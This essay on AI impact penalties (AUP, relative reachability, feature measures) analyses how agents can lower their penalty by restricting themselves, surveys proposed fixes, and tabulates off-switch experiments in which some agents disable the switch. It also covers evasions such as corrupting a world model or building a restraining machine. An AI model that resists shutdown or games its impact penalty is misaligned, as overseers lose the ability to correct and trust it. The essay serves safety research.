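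Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 term "preference for commitment" is closer. A person has this preference if they strictly prefer some smaller set of options to the full set. This is nearly Armstrong's formal definition, and Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, who orders the vegetarian meal either way, meets it.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, contrast this diner with a standard decision-maker, who values a menu only by its best item. Adding a worse item does not change the menu's value to the standard decision-maker, for the same reason that V(B) cannot exceed V(A), but it can change the value to the diner because of the term for temptation. Impact penalties contain a similar term, the value of the best available policy for another goal.

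The 2002 paper also shows that when the choices are finite and involve no chance, a planner of Strotz's kind behaves like a diner who always gives in because temptation is so strong. The reverse does not hold, because a diner may resist a temptation and lose some utility by doing so, which Strotz's planner never does. Armstrong's robot can behave like the diner who resists. With r = 5, γ = 0.8 and only the reward discounted, it takes the short route whether or not it can block itself, but the 31-turn block raises its total from +0.23 to +0.63.

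"Preference for commitment" is therefore the more accurate name for what Armstrong found, and the name affects where a designer would look for a remedy. A constant discount rate removes Strotz's problem, but under AUP the robot still gains from blocking itself when everything has the same constant discount rate. The other standard remedy is a commitment device, which is what the robot is willing to accept a loss to get.

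## Whether another baseline or penalty removes the incentive

If Armstrong's diagnosis is right, a repair has to stop the agent from lowering its penalty by giving up options. Researchers have proposed several changes to impact penalties, mostly to fix other faults. The calculations below apply these changes to Armstrong's gridworld, with γ = 0.8, p = 1, r = 2, and only the reward discounted.

### Changing the baseline

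In a July 2020 post under the name Vika, Krakovna criticizes the stepwise inaction baseline for a different reason. Suppose an agent gets a reward for driving to the end of a straight road. It must accelerate to get there, and the car then keeps moving even if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light, so the agent should stop and then accelerate again.

With the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty for the collision when it first accelerates, whether or not it later brakes, because the rollout predicts that the moving car will hit the pedestrian. Once the car is moving, doing nothing leads to the collision, so running the light adds no penalty and braking probably would. In a milder example, an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop has no reason to close it, because the open door is already part of the baseline.

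Braking at the light is offsetting, since it undoes an effect of the agent's own earlier action. A baseline that removes every incentive to offset therefore removes the useful ones too. Krakovna proposed returning to the inaction baseline, in which the car never left and the pedestrian is unharmed, and using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting. In the vase example, the agent would receive a reward of 1 at every step when the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. It would then have no reason to put the vase back, as long as the reward for each step exceeds the penalty. If designers cannot write such a reward, they could restart the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward.

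Adding a reward or restarting the baseline does not change the deviation measure, so the penalty still depends on the best policy available to the agent. In Armstrong's gridworld, the short route incurs a total penalty of 1.04 under the inaction baseline, and locking the south move for four turns reduces this to zero. A reward for every step spent on the blue button would strengthen the robot's incentive to do its task, but the lock would still reduce its penalty by 1.04. Restarting the baseline at the blue button would not remove the incentive to use the lock either, because the robot incurs the whole penalty before it gets there.

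Krakovna also suggested computing a single penalty at the start of the episode by comparing where the agent's policy leads after some number of steps with where inaction leads. If the designer draws the number of steps at random from 1 to 8, the expected penalty for the short route is 0.13, which the lock also removes.

One commenter proposed comparing each new state with the current one. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown, because a running agent that could keep running would incur a large penalty for letting people switch it off. This baseline also would not remove the incentive Armstrong described. Permanently blocking the south move would incur a single penalty of pγ⁷, or 0.21, and the short route would then incur no penalty. The total would be +0.13, compared with −0.27 without the block.

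Turner also suggested replacing the noop with a deliberately weak trained policy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related reference point that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for judging performance, in which the agent always delegates to a human. Either would change what the agent's action is compared with, but a penalty based on attainable values would still be calculated assuming the best available policy from then on.

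Another possibility is to penalize only the final state. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal by Charlie Griffin and colleagues in which the penalty at each step is

γ·d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁) − d(sₜ; s′ₜ)

In the discounted sum of these penalties over T steps, the middle terms cancel, leaving γᵀ·d(s_T; s′_T). Griffin and colleagues measured d on features of the world. If d instead measured access to the red button, the short route would incur no overall penalty, because the robot finishes seven steps from the button, as it began. The robot would then have no reason to block itself. But if the blue button were only five steps from the red one, the robot would finish with better access than it started with and would again have a reason to block itself. This penalty also preserves the incentive to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because the total depends only on the final comparison.

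### Computing the penalty outside the agent

A commenter under *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* suggested having something outside the agent compute the penalty as if the agent had not restricted itself. With this change, the robot would gain nothing from Armstrong's block. The evaluator would use the full action set on both sides of the comparison, so the red button would count as seven steps away whether or not the robot had blocked its south move. But the robot would stay put, because the short route is worth −0.27, so the designer would have to reduce the penalty's weight to get the task done.

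The same commenter mentioned an agent that breaks its own legs. Its list of actions stays the same, but walking no longer works. An evaluator that keeps the list fixed and predicts the results correctly will still measure a loss of ability. To cancel the effect, the evaluator would have to assume the legs were intact. It would then need a rule for telling deliberate damage from ordinary wear, or a worn-out robot would incur penalties for abilities it no longer has.

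The agent could also change its surroundings. Suppose the robot can close a barrier around the red button without using a turn, and the barrier reopens after 14 turns. The robot could wait beside it and step onto the button one turn after it opens, so the button is 15 turns away instead of seven. Closing the barrier incurs a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵), or 0.17, and the short route then incurs no penalty. The total is +0.16, the same as with the 12-turn block.

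In this version the robot keeps all its actions, and the evaluator makes no mistake. If the evaluator ignored the barrier, it would also ignore a real effect on anyone else who needed the button. Armstrong's point that a smaller action set and an altered state are nearly equivalent applies here too. External computation could even make matters worse if an agent that can no longer benefit from a harmless change to itself makes changes that affect other people instead.

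### Penalizing only losses

Penalizing only losses of ability removes the incentive in most versions of Armstrong's gridworld, but the agent may then resist shutdown, because staying switched on counts as a gain, which is not penalized.

Turner and colleagues tested this in their Correction world. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square, but the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. It cannot reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best outcome is for it to leave the switch alone and not finish the task.

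The table combines the results with those of Krakovna and colleagues, who also tested agents with an off-switch.

| Penalty | Baseline | Experiment | Agent disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, losses only | Inaction | Krakovna and colleagues | yes |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, gains and losses | Inaction | Krakovna and colleagues | no |
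| All penalties tested | Initial state | Krakovna and colleagues | no |
| Relative reachability, losses only | Inaction | Turner and colleagues | yes |
| AUP, losses only, with rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Turner and colleagues | yes |
| AUP, gains and losses, with rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Turner and colleagues | no |
| AUP, gains and losses, without rollouts | Stepwise inaction | Turner and colleagues | yes |
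| AUP, gains and losses, with rollouts | Inaction | Turner and colleagues | no |
| AUP, gains and losses | Initial state | Turner and colleagues | yes |

The groups disagree about the initial-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues think their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible, while Turner and colleagues attribute their agent's failure to how it handled delayed effects. The contrast between losses-only and two-sided penalties disappeared when Krakovna and colleagues used a world in which an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. The result therefore depends partly on how the designer models shutdown.

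Counting gains in attainable value is not enough without rollouts. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent remains switched on, and γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch immediately, the attainable value is 1/(1 − γ), or 250. If it does nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch at the next, so the value is 249. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. A rollout that continues past the shutdown raises the difference to about 250. As in Armstrong's problem, the error arises because the value after a noop is calculated as if the agent would then pursue the auxiliary reward as well as it can.

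### Measuring the world instead of the agent

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) offers a measure that does not involve the agent's abilities. As Naiff and Goel explain it, the designer chooses billions of features that describe the world in detail, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. The agent must keep them close to what they would have been without it. One way to write the measure is

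D = E[maxᵢ |φᵢ(s) − φᵢ(s′)|]

where φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s.

The formula does not involve a best policy, so blocking the south move does not reduce the penalty. A barrier around the red button would increase the penalty if one of the features recorded the barrier. The measure also covers damage that AUP can miss. In the discussion under Krakovna's post, Turner gave the example of breaking a vase on the other side of the planet, which would never affect how well the agent could pursue its auxiliary rewards.

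However, the measure does not directly limit the agent's power. An agent can gain new abilities without a penalty as long as the listed features stay the same, whereas Turner and colleagues designed AUP to discourage such gains. Naiff and Goel argue that extra power weakens reachability measures even more, because a powerful agent can change a great deal and still keep many states within reach.

The designer also has to choose the features well. Armstrong gave the example of an AI system whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial by comparison. On AXRP, Krakovna described another of Armstrong's examples, in which a robot might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This matters only if people had a special use for the water. Krakovna doubted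 that any impact measure could be useful without some information about human preferences.

Naiff and Goel warn that the agent could still evade the penalty another way. If it predicts the features with its own model of the world, it has an incentive to alter the model until the model predicts a low impact.

### Using the task reward as the auxiliary reward

In 2020 Turner proposed a version of AUP for much more capable agents, partly because of a loophole that resembles Armstrong's. An agent could build a machine that watches its behaviour and restrains it whenever it starts to pursue the auxiliary reward. Its measured ability to earn the auxiliary reward would stay the same while its power to pursue its real task grew. Turner proposed using the task reward R itself as the auxiliary reward, so that an agent restrained in this way would also be less able to earn its task reward.

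Turner made three more changes. The penalty leaves out the immediate reward, counts only gains in ability, and divides them by what the agent would lose by waiting one step:

λ·max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅))

Here s′ is the state after the agent's action, and s″ is the state after a noop. If the agent loses nothing by waiting, the denominator is zero and it does nothing. In the Correction world, the agent disabled the off-switch under this penalty only when λ was 0.125 or less, whereas under the earlier version without rollouts it did so for any λ up to 1.

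The blocks in Armstrong's example would not affect this penalty, because the red button no longer matters and the short route requires no southward moves. But every efficient step towards the goal would incur a large penalty. For each of the first seven steps towards the blue button, it would be λ/γ, or 1.25λ, however little the step improved the robot's prospects.

Turner did not consider the problem solved. Armstrong had pointed out privately that an agent could still undermine AUP by restricting itself or delegating to a second agent. Turner basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would avoid the incentive. Turner also wrote that one of the main remaining problems was an incentive to commit to permanent inaction as soon as possible.

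### Penalties in work from 2025 and 2026

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, from January 2025, combines the stepwise baseline with a losses-only penalty averaged over random auxiliary rewards. The agent crosses a small grid and can smash vats in its way. In the simplest world, 3.8% of the vats survived without the penalty and 99.5% with it. But when a person was trapped in a vat, the penalty alone reduced the rescue rate to 0.3%. Adding a reward for improving the person's prospects raised it to 99.8%.

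An agent that steps into a vat stays trapped for the rest of the episode, so these worlds allow a kind of self-restriction. But a trapped agent cannot reach its goal, which makes this a poor test of Armstrong's argument. The method for learning auxiliary values may accidentally offer some protection. Each update keeps the higher of the old and new estimates, so a restriction not recorded in the state would never lower the estimates. The agent would still incur penalties as if it were unrestricted, as under the external-computation proposal.

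*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* replaces attainable values with scores for states. Its low-impact term is the average change in those scores from the agent's belief about the current state to its belief after acting. The formula doesn't use a best policy, so losing an action affects the term only if one of the scores reflects that loss. But because the baseline is the current state, the term also counts changes that would have happened anyway.

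The framework has separate, higher-priority terms for deferring to people and keeping the off-switch working. These could make losses-only penalties more practical, since the impact term would no longer have to protect the switch, although it would still not penalize other gains in power. The framework also requires that the agent have no incentive to shut itself down, which rules out one extreme form of self-restriction.

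*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller language models or simple rules. After each action, the method updates the penalty weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the observed loss, α is the target rate of undesirable outcomes and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

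Whether the agent benefits from restricting itself under this method depends on the scores. If an overseer judges a code change on its content, the agent has no reason to discard options. But the method also allows AUP's Q-functions as scores, and using them would bring back Armstrong's problem. The method's guarantee relies on a high enough λ making the agent choose the baseline action, but raising λ has no effect on an action with zero penalty, such as each step the robot takes after setting its 31-turn block.

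Other recent work measures outcomes directly. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the expected outcome and subtracts β times the action's rate of harm relative to a reference action. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a fixed set of checks to compare an agent's changes with what the user authorized. These checks detected unauthorized changes in 8.4% of runs on tasks that contained traps but no ambiguity. An agent cannot improve its result on either measure just by becoming less capable.

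Abilities do matter in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), but in the opposite direction. An action has a side effect if it changes designated external records or systems, compared with a noop, and the agent cannot easily reverse the change on its own. An agent that gave up its ability to reverse changes would therefore have more side effects. The designated items include security permissions, so giving up its own permissions could also count as a side effect.

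*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses a veto based on harm to other people. In a small simulated world, an agent has its own task, but people sometimes ask it for water. An action scores 1 if the agent can still avoid all harm afterwards, 0.2 if the best it can guarantee is a missed request, and 0 if someone will be poisoned. The agent may not choose an action that scores below 0.5 when a better one is available.

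This score depends on what the agent can do later, but the agent lowers it by restricting itself. An action that would leave the agent unable to bring water scores 0.2, so the veto rules it out. This protection works only if the model predicts the restriction in advance. If the agent discovers only afterwards that it cannot bring water, there may be no action that scores at least 0.5. The rule then permits any action with the highest score, which can include ignoring the request and carrying on with its own task.
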